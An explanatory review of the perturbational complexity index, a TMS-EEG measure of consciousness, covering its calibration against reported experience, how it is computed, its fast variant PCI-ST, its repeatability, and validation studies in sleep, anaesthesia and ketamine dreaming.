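# The perturbational complexity index: calibrating a measure of consciousness and extending it beyond the human brain

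## Why a measure of consciousness needs calibrating

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. Neuroscientists use it to estimate whether a person who cannot speak or move is conscious. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced the index. A person who scores above 0.31 counts as having the capacity for consciousness. Researchers set that cutoff using people who could say, at the time or after waking, whether they had been experiencing anything. They have since used the index on patients who give no answers, on laboratory animals and on pieces of living brain tissue.

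Doctors normally judge consciousness from behaviour, but severe brain injury can leave a patient conscious and unable to respond. A patient who is paralysed, can no longer hear or cannot understand instructions can fail every bedside test and still be aware of what is going on in the room. Similarly, a patient under general anaesthesia who has lost contact with the surroundings may still be having experiences. Mistakes in diagnosis after brain injury matter because families and doctors consider the diagnosis when deciding whether to continue life support.

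### Clinical categories

Neurologists classify patients who have survived a coma by their observable behaviour. Rosanova, Gosseries and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery of cortical effective connectivity and recovery of consciousness in vegetative patients*, give the usual criteria. A patient in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, has periods of wakefulness with open eyes but shows only reflexes, even under careful testing. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows slight and fluctuating signs of behaviour beyond reflexes, such as following a moving object with the eyes or obeying a simple command. Once the patient can communicate reliably, the diagnosis changes to emergence from the minimally conscious state. Locked-in syndrome is a different condition, in which a fully aware person is almost completely paralysed and may be able to signal only by moving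 the eyes up and down.

The standard instrument for these diagnoses is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. An examiner gives a fixed series of prompts and scores the patient's hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. Responsiveness comes and goes, so a single examination can easily miss it. Rosanova and colleagues therefore examined their patients every other day, four times in a week, before diagnosing them. Even so, the two states are hard to tell apart at the bedside, and *Vegetative versus Minimally Conscious States* (Ragazzoni, Pirulli and colleagues, 2013) describes errors as frequent.

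Brain recordings give some idea of what the bedside examination misses. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, pooled data from six centres on 241 patients who made no visible response to commands. Staff asked them to carry out a mental task, such as imagining playing tennis, during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain) or electroencephalography (EEG, which records voltages from the scalp). Sixty patients (25%) produced the brain activity that the task calls for. About half of the 60 already had a diagnosis of minimally conscious state, based on signs such as visual tracking. Among patients whom the scale placed in coma or a vegetative state, the proportion was about one in five (roughly 28 in 140, calculated from the published percentages). This was a convenience sample, so the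 figure is not an estimate for all such patients, but it is far too large to be explained by occasional careless examinations.

### What "conscious" means here

The word "consciousness" has several meanings, and the index concerns only one. A person is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that person, a phrase that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard in 1974. Pain, the taste of honey and a vivid dream are all conscious experiences. Intelligence, self-knowledge and the ability to describe one's experiences are separate matters.

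Being conscious at all also differs from being conscious of something in particular. Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, compare being conscious at all to a car's engine running, whatever driving mode the car is in. Many tests look for a particular experience, on the reasoning that a patient who hears a tone or feels pain must be conscious. A negative result on such a test is hard to interpret, because a dreaming person may hear nothing of the outside world and still have a rich experience. Casali, in *Probing the Brain's Capacity for Consciousness*, a doctoral thesis that preceded the 2013 paper, gives this as a reason to look instead for the conditions that any experience would need.

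Descriptions of the index use the word "capacity" to mean what the brain can support in its present condition. Negro and Mudrik use it more broadly, to include a system that is not conscious now but could be if circumstances changed. A healthy person under deep anaesthesia has the capacity in that broader sense but not in Casali's narrower one.

### Calibration, sensitivity and specificity

Calibrating a measure means establishing what its readings indicate by checking them against cases whose state is already known from another source. A home pregnancy test, for example, responds to the concentration of a hormone in urine, and the manufacturer has to choose a cutoff above which a line appears. Suppose the manufacturer tries the test on 100 women whom ultrasound has shown to be pregnant and 100 whom it has shown not to be. If the line appears for 97 of the pregnant women, the test's sensitivity,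 the share of people with the condition whom it detects, is 97%. If no line appears for 96 of the others, its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears, is 96%. Lowering the cutoff would detect more pregnancies but also produce more false positives.

Both figures describe the population the manufacturer tested. Some testicular tumours secrete the same hormone, so a man with one can test positive. The strip has detected the hormone correctly, but the result doesn't indicate pregnancy.

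Tests for hidden consciousness can be much better at avoiding false alarms than at detecting conscious patients. Bodien and colleagues also gave their mental tasks to 112 patients who could visibly follow commands or speak intelligibly, and only 43 of them (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG. If visible behaviour is taken as proof of consciousness, the tasks missed more than 60% of the patients they should have detected. The tasks demand minutes of sustained attention, which makes them less sensitive, but the centres accepted this to keep false alarms rare, since a brain is unlikely to produce the right pattern by accident.

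The false-positive rate has to be measured, and it depends heavily on the analysis. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings from patients who had been given no command. Seven produced few false positives, but the other three produced them in 14% to 23% of patients. One of the three treated several estimates from the same command period as independent evidence, and correcting this cut its false-positive rate among new patients from 22.9% to 0.8%. These positives were false as evidence of command-following, but many of the patients may well have been conscious. The study therefore does not give a specificity for consciousness, which would require testing people known to be unconscious.

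### Report as the starting standard

No instrument detects consciousness independently, and the evidence that a person is conscious ultimately rests on people's reports. Sceptics conclude that calibration is impossible. Michel sets out their argument, which the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine has pressed hardest, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*. They argue that calibrating a procedure requires a second valid way of detecting the same thing, but researchers treat introspection as the only valid way of detecting consciousness, so nobody can tell when an introspective report is wrong.

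Michel answers that the second procedure need not be perfect. If two methods that rest on different assumptions keep giving the same result, they are most likely measuring the same thing, and where they disagree, at least one of them needs correcting. For example, people first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with sensations of hot and cold, but later had good reason to trust the readings over those sensations. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, and the water cannot be both.

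Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees with Michel's conclusion but doubts that the thermometer comparison supports it. The two hands are in the same bucket, whereas two people who describe their mental imagery differently may have different imagery. Another worry is that every measure of consciousness other than people's reports was validated by matching those reports, so it seems odd to use one to overrule them. Mckilliam proposes treating consciousness as a natural kind, a real grouping in nature whose features occur together, and comparing measures repeatedly to find which of them doesn't fit with the others.

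Most of this dispute concerns fine-grained reports, such as whether somebody saw a shape flashed on a screen for a few milliseconds. The index relies on much simpler reports of whether a person was having any experience at all. An awake, healthy adult who says she is having experiences is about as safe a case as the science has. Negro and Mudrik call such cases, on which nearly everyone agrees, consensus cases. Reports of having had no experience are less secure. A person who says this after waking from deep sleep may have forgotten a dream, and no later question can fully establish whether she did.

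### From magnetic pulses to a single number

The index grew out of experiments with TMS-EEG, which combines two older techniques. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head carries a current of around 5,000 amperes for a few hundred microseconds. The resulting magnetic field passes through the scalp and skull and induces an electric field in a fairly small area of the brain near the coil, acting more strongly on the surface than on deeper structures (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*). EEG electrodes record the brain's response millisecond by millisecond, and researchers average the responses to a hundred or more pulses to distinguish them from background activity. Because the pulse stimulates the cortex directly, the patient does not have to hear, understand or do anything. The coil makes an audible click, so experimenters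 play masking noise through earphones to keep the brain's reaction to the sound out of the recording.

Two ideas about experience guided the work. Each experience is differentiated, meaning that it is one particular experience out of an enormous number that a person could have had. It is also integrated, so a person who sees a red ball does not experience its redness and roundness separately. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, builds on both ideas. Tononi and Massimini explain in *Why Does Consciousness Fade in Early Sleep?* that, according to IIT, a system is conscious to the extent that it has a large repertoire of possible states and yet does not divide into causally independent parts. The theory defines a measure of this, but at the time of their article researchers could calculate it exhaustively only for simple artificial networks.

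Sleep offered a coarser way to test the idea. People who wake from deep sleep early in the night often have nothing to report, although during that sleep their cortical neurons keep firing at about the same rate as in quiet wakefulness and sensory signals still reach the cortex. Something other than the amount of activity must have changed. To find it, researchers can send a pulse to one area, which shows directly which other areas it can influence. Recording spontaneous activity would not be enough, because two areas can be active together without either affecting the other.

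In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, Massimini, Ferrarelli, Huber and colleagues (2005) applied pulses to the premotor cortex of volunteers as they fell asleep. During quiet wakefulness, the first response, at about 15 milliseconds, led to waves that spread to connected areas several centimetres away. During deep sleep, the first response was stronger, but it died out quickly and did not spread. In *Breakdown in cortical effective connectivity during midazolam-induced loss of consciousness*, Ferrarelli, Massimini and colleagues saw much the same under the sedative midazolam. In rapid eye movement sleep, when people are almost paralysed but describe vivid dreams on waking, the response became complex again.

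A stronger pulse in a different place produced a second kind of failure. Massimini, Ferrarelli, Esser and colleagues (2007), in *Triggering sleep slow waves by transcranial magnetic stimulation*, found that suitable pulses could set off a full slow wave, the large, slow swing in voltage typical of deep sleep. When the coil was over the middle of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, the wave spread outward across much of the brain, but the areas it reached all responded in roughly the same way. Tononi and Massimini trace both failures to the tendency of neurons in sleeping cortex to fall silent together after being active, which either stops the response where it began or spreads the same silence across the brain.

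Rosanova and colleagues tested the method at the bedside on 17 patients, counting how many cortical sites the strongest currents reached after each pulse. In the first group, four of the five vegetative patients gave a simple local response, and the fifth, who had brain damage from lack of oxygen, gave none. The five minimally conscious and two locked-in patients all gave complex, far-reaching responses. These results match the bedside diagnoses, so they cannot show that the method is more accurate than the diagnoses it is supposed to improve on. The researchers also followed a second group of five patients from the end of coma. Three of them recovered, and in those three the complex response was already present on the day after the first behavioural signs of consciousness, before the patients could communicate and when their ordinary EEG had barely changed.

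Counting the sites that respond works for local responses, which score low. But it would give a high score to the oil-spot wave, which covers much of the cortex in a person who is deeply asleep. Measures of variety such as entropy have the opposite weakness, because they don't measure whether parts of the brain affect one another. Casali and colleagues wanted a single scale that would give both local and stereotyped responses low scores and let them compare different people, drugs and injuries. They recorded which parts of the cortex responded at which moments and measured how far a computer could compress the resulting table. A local response leaves the table nearly empty and a stereotyped one fills it with repetition, so both compress well.

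The 2013 paper covered healthy adults who were awake, asleep or under anaesthesia, along with 20 brain-injured patients. Researchers have since applied the index or its variants to larger groups of patients, rats and mice, slices of cortex in a dish, cerebral hemispheres surgically disconnected from the rest of the brain, and computer simulations. There are now proposals to apply it to organoids, which are small clusters of neural tissue grown from stem cells, and to artificial agents, for which researchers would first have to define what counts as a pulse and a response.

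## How the index is computed from a pulse and a recording

The index is computed from the brain's average response to a long series of identical pulses. Casali and colleagues recorded the responses with 60 electrodes. They averaged 150 responses in the recording that illustrates their method, and many of their sessions had 200 or more pulses. At about one pulse every two seconds, a session of 200 takes about seven minutes.

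### Recording and averaging

A magnetic pulse would overwhelm an ordinary EEG amplifier. Casali's thesis describes an amplifier that holds its output constant from just before the pulse until 2 milliseconds after it, so the recording is clean no later than 8 milliseconds after the pulse. A navigation system compares the coil's position with a scan of the person's head and warns the experimenter if the coil drifts more than 3 millimetres from its target. It also estimates the electric field in the cortex under the coil. In the healthy volunteers, the field was between 80 and 160 volts per metre.

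Researchers discard the recordings from pulses during which the person blinked or tensed a facial muscle, then average the rest. The brain's ongoing activity has no fixed timing relative to the pulse, so it tends to cancel out in the average, while anything the pulse causes at a regular delay remains.

Averaging is especially important here because random noise is the hardest signal to compress, so a raw recording could get a high score from its noise alone.

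### From voltages to the response matrix

Each electrode picks up currents from a wide area of cortex, so neighbouring electrodes record much the same signal. Casali and colleagues therefore estimated the currents at 3,004 points, called sources, on a model of the cortical surface. They modelled the head as three nested spheres to calculate the voltage that a current at any source would produce at each electrode.

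Working backwards from voltages to currents is harder, because infinitely many arrangements of current across the 3,004 sources would produce the same 60 voltages. Casali chose among them by favouring those with little total current and similar activity in neighbouring sources. This method locates activity to within a few centimetres. The 3,004 estimates contain far fewer than 3,004 independent signals, because each is a weighted sum of the same 60 voltages.

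The researchers then have to decide which of these currents the pulse caused. They use a test that the 2013 paper calls a bootstrap procedure and the thesis describes as a comparison with shuffled data. For each pulse, a computer either swaps the stretches of recording before and after it or leaves them in place, at random and with equal odds. It then averages all the pulses again. If the pulse had no effect, the shuffling should make no difference, so 1,000 shuffles show how large an average current can become by chance.

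Casali took the largest current anywhere in the cortex from each shuffle and counted a real current as significant only if it exceeded 99% of those maxima. Testing each of the 3,004 sources separately at the 1% level would instead have produced about 30 false positives at every moment.

The result is the response matrix, which has one row for each source and one column for each moment. A cell is 1 if the source was significantly active at that moment and 0 if it was not. Casali sampled the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse roughly every 2.8 milliseconds, which gave 106 columns and 318,424 cells. This step discards the strength of the response, since a current that barely passes the test and one ten times larger both become a 1.

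The order of the rows has no meaning of its own, but it affects how well the matrix compresses. No computer could try every order of 3,004 rows to find the one that compresses best, so Casali approximated the best order by sorting the rows according to the number of ones they contained.

### Counting patterns

One definition of a string's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that can print it. No method can compute that length for every string, so researchers use approximations. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published one of the best known in 1976, and their later work on the same idea led to the compression used in ZIP files.

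*Beyond Typical Strings* (2026) gives the 1976 rule in simple terms: at each step, find the longest match with the text so far and extend it by one new symbol. Each extended match counts as one pattern. Take the string 0001101001000101. The first 0 is new, so it is a pattern by itself. The two zeros after it match what has gone before (a match may overlap the text it copies), and adding the next symbol gives 001, which is new. Continuing to the end divides the string like this:

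0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101

The final 101 has occurred before, starting at the fifth symbol. The string ends before more symbols can make it new, but by convention it is still counted as a pattern, which brings the total to six.

Casali ran the same kind of search down each column of the response matrix, also checking earlier columns for matches. The count therefore goes up when a new arrangement of active and inactive sources appears.

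A longer string will usually contain more patterns, so the count needs a standard of comparison. Casali and colleagues define the index as

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

where c is the number of patterns, L is the number of cells in the matrix and H is the source entropy. The source entropy depends only on p, the share of cells that are ones:

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H equals 1 when half the cells are ones, about 0.47 when a tenth are, and about 0.08 when one in a hundred is. For a very long random sequence of length L, the number of patterns approaches L × H / log₂(L). The index is therefore the number of patterns in the matrix divided by the number expected in a random sequence with the same length and share of ones. Without H in the formula, the score would partly reflect how much of the cortex responded, which depends heavily on the strength of the pulse.

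In the example, six of the 16 symbols are ones, so H is 0.954. The base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4, so the score is 6 × 4 / (16 × 0.954), or about 1.57. The table compares this string with three others of the same length.

| String | Patterns (c) | Source entropy (H) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001101001000101 | 6 | 0.954 | 1.57 |
| 0101010101010101 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0000000000000001 | 2 | 0.337 | 1.48 |
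| 0000000000000000 | 2 | 0 | undefined |

The score of 1.57 exceeds 1, the value meant to indicate complete randomness, because the comparison with a random sequence is exact only in the limit of infinite length. According to *Properties of maximum Lempel-Ziv complexity strings* (2013), binary strings may need more than 10⁵⁰ symbols to reach the theoretical limit. Both 16 and 318,424 symbols are far too few, although the error is much smaller at 318,424.

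Length also affects the score of a perfectly regular string. The alternating string in the table scores 0.75, but if it continued for 1,024 symbols, it would still have only three patterns and would score 0.03. Two laboratories that used different numbers of sources or time points could therefore get different scores from the same brain response.

For a matrix the size of Casali's, L / log₂(L) is about 17,400. If a tenth of the cells were ones, a random sequence would have about 8,200 patterns. A score of 0.51 would then correspond to about 4,200 patterns.

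The direction of the search also matters. Casali computed a second version of the index that searches along the rows, counting patterns in time within each source. Across 116 sessions, the two versions had a correlation of 0.98. But the row version gave 0.22 to 0.31 for healthy people who were awake and 0.06 to 0.15 for those who were unconscious. None of those waking scores exceeds the cutoff of 0.31, which researchers set using the column version. Both versions separate the two groups, but each needs its own cutoff.

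### Responses too small to score

The last row of the table shows a pulse with no detectable effect. Every cell in the matrix is 0, so the source entropy is 0 and the formula requires dividing by zero. The same happens when every cell is 1. In both cases the index is undefined, rather than zero or low.

A matrix that is almost empty can score too high. The third string in the table is very simple, with only a single 1, but it scores 1.48, nearly as much as the irregular string, because its source entropy is so small. In a real recording, a few false positives in an otherwise empty matrix could inflate the score in the same way.

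Casali therefore set a minimum response. More than 1% of the cells had to be ones, which corresponds to a source entropy above 0.08. The 1% threshold matches the false-positive rate the significance test allows. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the size of the average voltage after the pulse with its range beforehand, also had to exceed 1.5. All the sessions Casali scored met both conditions.

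In the 2013 paper, researchers used brain scans to aim the pulse away from visible lesions, because damaged cortex may not respond even if the rest of the brain is working. A missing response could mean that the cortex cannot respond, or only that the coil was in the wrong place.

### Local and uniform responses

Casali and colleagues illustrate the scoring with one volunteer, whom they tested awake and in deep sleep. While the volunteer was awake, the response to a pulse of 90 volts per metre scored 0.51. During sleep, the same pulse produced only a local response, which scored 0.21, and a pulse of 160 volts per metre set off a slow wave, which scored 0.23. (The thesis gives the two sleep values the other way round, but they are close enough for this to make little difference.)

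The strong pulse produced a large response but a low score because many sources were active together for a long time. Once the algorithm has recorded one column, it can copy most of the columns that follow, just as it can copy the rest of the alternating string after the first two symbols.

The local response scores low mainly because of how its ones are arranged in the matrix. Dividing by source entropy largely corrects for their small number, so the same number of ones scattered at random would score close to 1. In the sleeping volunteer, they were bunched in a small set of rows and in the early columns, and the rest of the matrix was blank. Both the bunching and the blank area are easy to compress.

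Counting patterns column by column, Casali found that the count stopped growing within 120 milliseconds in people who were asleep or under anaesthesia, but was still growing after 200 milliseconds in people who were awake. On average, the waking scores rose above the highest unconscious score about 100 milliseconds after the pulse.

Two very different responses get almost the same index value, so one cannot tell from the value which of them occurred. Virmani and Nagaraj (2016), in *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information*, make a related criticism. They point out that Casali and colleagues never showed how index values correspond to amounts of integration and differentiation, the two properties the index is meant to capture together. They also object that each score comes from stimulating a single region, and describe the index's link with integrated information theory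 as weak.

Casali is blunter in the thesis, calling the similarities to IIT superficial. In IIT, information concerns a system's possible internal states, whereas Casali was interested in a person's access to what they experience.

Virmani and Nagaraj propose an alternative that perturbs every element of a network in turn, once with a random signal and once with a constant one, and compares the complexity of the other elements' responses. They tested it on simulated networks of three to five logic gates. The alternative has a clearer theoretical basis, but it is much further from use on patients because nobody can perturb every element of a human cortex this way.

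The criticism makes a score of 0.40, for example, harder to interpret beyond comparing it with scores from people whose state was known. It does not affect the index's ability to separate waking from deep sleep, which experiments can test.

### PCI-ST, a faster variant

The original method needs a brain scan and a dense set of electrodes to estimate sources, and it takes several minutes of computing for each session. It is also difficult to apply to recordings from electrodes inside the brain, which sit at scattered points. Some of the same researchers later developed a variant called PCI-ST (ST for "state transitions"), which works directly on the recorded voltages, without source estimates or a matrix of zeros and ones.

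Sixty electrodes record overlapping mixtures of signals. The first step uses principal component analysis to convert these into a smaller set of uncorrelated signals, called components, ordered by how much of the response each accounts for. The method keeps enough components to cover 99% of the response's strength, then drops any that barely rise above the background. The more the response differs from place to place, the more components it needs.

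The second step measures how much each component fluctuates over time. For every pair of moments, a computer calculates the difference between the component's values and labels the pair "near" if the difference is below a threshold and "far" otherwise. A state transition is a change in this label from one time step to the next. A component that rises and falls repeatedly produces many more transitions than a single slow wave.

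Background activity also produces transitions, so the method counts them separately before and after the pulse. It then looks for the threshold at which the response exceeds the background by the most. The score for one component is

ΔNST = T × max [NST(response) − 1.2 × NST(baseline)]

where NST is the average number of transitions, T is the number of time samples in the response, and the maximum is over all thresholds. PCI-ST is the sum of these scores over all the components. The developers chose the factor of 1.2 because it gave the best separation between conscious and unconscious people in their data, so the measure was partly tuned on the cases used to test it.

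PCI-ST takes under a second to compute, compared with about four and a half minutes for the original. When the developers ran both on the same 382 recordings from healthy people, the scores had a correlation of 0.82. But the two indices have very different scales. PCI-ST averaged about 48 in people who were awake and about 14 in people who were asleep or anaesthetised. It is a sum of counts that isn't compared with a random sequence, so it has no natural maximum of 1. Even a deeply unconscious person will score far above the original cutoff of 0.31, so anyone who uses PCI-ST has to set a new one.

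That cutoff also depends on the equipment. When the developers recalculated the scores from eight electrodes instead of 60, the waking values fell by 28% on average. The developers set a separate cutoff for each arrangement of electrodes. Waking scores also rose with the number of pulses, up to about 150, while scores in unconscious people hardly changed, so a recording with too few pulses could make a conscious person look less conscious.

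The two measures can also score a steady rhythm differently. It compresses very well, so the original index would be low, but it contains many transitions, which raise PCI-ST. The developers expect PCI-ST to be accurate only for brief responses that die away before a rhythm can repeat many times.

### Repeatability and preprocessing

A score is useful for diagnosis only if a second measurement gives about the same result. *Assessing the Intra- and Inter-Subject Reliability of the Perturbational Complexity Index (PCI)* (Caulfield, Savoca and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements of the original index in nine healthy adults, taken three times within a week at three sites on the cortex. It gives the results as intraclass correlations. An intraclass correlation is near 0 when one person's repeated scores differ as much as scores from different people, and 1 when each person gets the same score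 every time.

| Site of the pulse | Reliability across three sessions |
|---|---|
| Parietal cortex | 0.927 |
| Motor cortex | 0.857 |
| Premotor cortex | 0.737 |

Scores from different sites in the same person on the same day agreed much less well, with a correlation of 0.480, although the group averages for the three sites did not differ significantly. Casali and colleagues also found no effect of site on the average. The averages can be similar even when each person's scores vary by site, because one person may score higher at the parietal site and another at the motor site. Caulfield and colleagues recommend testing at least two sites, preferably parietal and motor. Their sample was small, with nine people, and all of them were awake and healthy, so the figures may not apply to injured brains.

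Ziemann and colleagues distinguish relative reliability, which is whether people keep their positions relative to one another, from absolute reliability, which is how much one person's measurement varies when nothing about the person has changed. TMS-EEG studies have mostly examined relative reliability, but a cutoff depends on absolute reliability. If a patient's score drifts from 0.35 to 0.28 between sessions, the classification changes, even if every other patient's score has drifted by the same amount. Ziemann and colleagues add that researchers have barely studied either kind of reliability for measures other than the evoked voltages.

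*EEG Responses to TMS Are Sensitive to Changes in the Perturbation Parameters* (Casarotto, Romero Lauro and colleagues, 2010) reports 92 comparisons between pairs of voltage recordings from ten volunteers. According to Casali's thesis, an average of 11.5% of the response differed significantly when the researchers moved the coil to another site, and 10.9% when they changed the pulse's strength. When they kept everything the same, only 0.3% differed on the same day and 0.4% a week later. The response is therefore stable only if the experimenter reproduces the pulse closely.

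In a systematic review of 18 studies, Bertazzoli (2025) found that the later parts of the response were more repeatable than the early ones. This seems encouraging for the index, since waking and unconscious scores separate mainly in the later parts.

A response can be repeatable without coming from direct stimulation of the cortex. *Evoked EEG Responses to TMS Targeting Regions Outside the Primary Motor Cortex* compared real pulses with sham ones, which imitate the experience of a pulse without stimulating the cortex in the same way. From about 90 milliseconds onwards, the responses to sham pulses were highly repeatable too. People hear the coil click and feel it tap the scalp, and their brains react consistently to both. The masking noise is very important because these reactions, if they got into the response matrix, could raise an awake person's score and be weaker in someone asleep.

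Recordings from inside the brain help to rule out the possibility that complexity drops in sleep only because the brain reacts less to the noise of the coil. PCI-ST was tested in nine patients with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted before surgery. Small electrical pulses through these electrodes make no click and do not touch the scalp. PCI-ST was lower in deep sleep than in waking at all 42 stimulation sites, by 46.5% on average. Sounds and taps could still distort an individual score from a magnetic pulse.

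The way researchers clean the data also affects the result. *The impact of artifact removal approaches on TMS EEG signal* reports a comparison of four preprocessing pipelines on the same recordings from 16 people. The size and repeatability of the response differed considerably between pipelines. After 100 milliseconds, the maps of voltage across the scalp were similar across pipelines, with correlations above 0.8. Before 100 milliseconds, the correlations between waveforms ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

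The test did not include the index itself. Turning currents into ones and zeros might remove some of the differences, or it might exaggerate them, because a small change in voltage can push a source across the threshold for significance. A laboratory that uses the 0.31 cutoff with its own cleaning procedure would have to check this on people whose state it already knows.

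## Experiments on healthy people whose state was known

Researchers calibrated and tested the index in three stages. In 2013, they compared healthy people who were awake, asleep or under anaesthesia. In 2015, they tested unresponsive people who afterwards described long dreams. In 2016, they validated the cutoff of 0.31 on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious.

### Waking, sleep and anaesthesia

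Casali and colleagues calculated the index for 152 sessions of TMS-EEG in 32 healthy adults. They recorded all 32 awake and 24 of them unconscious as well, six in deep sleep and six under each of three anaesthetics (midazolam, propofol and xenon). Eight further sessions covered light sedation, the onset of sleep, and rapid eye movement (REM) sleep.

| State | People | Range of scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
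| Awake | 32 | 0.44 to 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23 to 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Propofol | 6 | 0.13 to 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12 to 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Light propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34 to 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Onset of sleep | 1 | 0.39 | – |
| REM sleep | 1 | 0.46 | – |

Scores were at most 0.31 in unconscious sessions and at least 0.44 in waking sessions. Waking scores did not depend significantly on the strength of the pulse, the side of the head stimulated, or whether the person's eyes were open. Complexity fell during natural sleep and under all three drugs, which act on the brain in different ways, so the fall is not specific to one anaesthetic.

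The number of sessions makes the evidence look larger than it is. Of the 110 waking sessions, 72 came from eight volunteers, whom the researchers stimulated repeatedly at different sites and strengths. The 42 unconscious sessions came from 24 people. The study was also open-label, so the researchers knew which state each recording came from.

Casali and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating". Their cutoff of 0.31 was the highest score any unconscious person got, not a value chosen in advance and then tested, so it was bound to classify those 24 people correctly.

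The evidence that the 24 were unconscious was also indirect. The researchers counted drugged volunteers as unconscious if they failed to respond to mild prodding or shaking, and relied on the EEG sleep stage for sleepers. Such evidence is a weak standard for an index meant to be independent of behaviour. The REM sleeper, by contrast, described a dream on waking, and that volunteer's score of 0.46 fell within the waking range.

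Casali and colleagues had data from only one dreamer, so they asked for further tests in dreaming and under ketamine, two conditions in which people are conscious but cut off from their surroundings.

### Conscious but unresponsive

People who are awake differ from people in deep sleep in more than consciousness. They can also answer questions, notice what is happening in the room and remember it later. An index that tracked only the ability to respond would therefore have separated waking from deep sleep and anaesthesia just as well.

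Dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia can help distinguish these explanations. People in REM sleep barely respond to the outside world, but they often report dreams when woken, and *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* puts the share of REM awakenings that produce a dream report at 82%. Ketamine leaves patients unresponsive enough for surgery, yet many describe vivid dreams afterwards. Scores in both conditions should be low if the index tracks responsiveness and high if it tracks consciousness.

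Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015), in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, tested this on 18 healthy volunteers. They randomly assigned six to each drug and recorded the response to 150 to 200 pulses while the volunteers were awake. Then they gave the drug until the volunteers reached the deepest level of a standard sedation scale, at which a person responds to no outside stimulus, and repeated the recording with the same settings. In each group, three people received the pulses over the premotor cortex and three over the parietal cortex. A few minutes after the volunteers became responsive again, the researchers asked what, if anything, they had experienced.

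| Drug | Awake: mean (range) | Unresponsive: mean (range) | Reported an experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) | 0.24 (0.20 to 0.30) | 0 of 6 |
| Xenon | 0.47 (0.44 to 0.53) | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.24) | 0 of 6, one unsure |
| Ketamine | 0.48 (0.41 to 0.58) | 0.44 (0.35 to 0.55) | 6 of 6 |

The propofol, xenon and ketamine groups were equally unresponsive, but only the ketamine group kept high scores. All six people in that group described long, emotional dreams with a story and no connection to the laboratory. Propofol lowered the score by keeping the response near the coil, while xenon lowered it by producing a single slow wave that spread widely. These patterns resembled the responses to weak and strong pulses, respectively, in the sleeping volunteer described earlier.

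Other brain measures do not make the same distinction. Researchers have proposed the P3b, a voltage change about a third of a second after an unexpected sound, as a sign of consciousness, but earlier studies had found that ketamine suppresses it as much as propofol does. Both drugs also weaken connections from the front of the brain to the back. Sarasso and colleagues suggest that these measures reflect contact with the surroundings or the control of behaviour, while the index comes closer to measuring the capacity for experience.

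All six results were correct, but with so few results the true error rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The drop from 0.48 to 0.44 under ketamine was not statistically significant, but six people are too few to show that ketamine leaves complexity unchanged.

A harder problem is that everyone given ketamine reported dreaming and nobody given the two comparison drugs did, so any other difference between ketamine and those drugs could also explain the scores. Sarasso and colleagues note that propofol strengthens the brain's main inhibitory signals and xenon opens potassium channels that help neurons stop firing. Ketamine does neither, and it raises the level of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that is also abundant in the cortex during REM sleep.

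These differences may be what allows the brain to keep having experiences under ketamine. But they also mean that ketamine and REM sleep share features other than dreaming, so they are not fully independent tests. Stronger evidence would come from comparing people who dreamed with people who did not, all in the same state and on the same dose of the same drug.

### The benchmark of 150 people

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, assembled a much larger benchmark group before testing patients who could not communicate. It included 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries but able to communicate. The brain-injured people mattered because the researchers intended to use the cutoff on damaged brains, and testing them might show whether an injury could lower the score of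 a patient who was plainly conscious.

Each person had to be able to confirm the presence or absence of consciousness. Awake people could do this on the spot. People who had been unresponsive did it afterwards, and their answers decided which group they belonged to. A volunteer under ketamine and one under propofol might lie equally still, but the first went into the conscious group after describing a dream and the second into the unconscious group after reporting nothing. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, list the conditions on each side:

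- Conscious: wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia.
- Unconscious: non-REM sleep, and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon.

Casarotto and colleagues chose the cutoff with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which tries every possible cutoff to find the best compromise between sensitivity and specificity. A cutoff of 0.31 classified everyone correctly, so sensitivity and specificity were both 100%.

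When two groups don't overlap, any cutoff between the highest unconscious score and the lowest conscious one separates them perfectly, so the analysis cannot identify a single best cutoff. In the earlier healthy data, for example, 0.40 would have separated waking from unconsciousness as well as 0.31. The ketamine results narrow the choice considerably, because one of the dreamers scored only 0.35.

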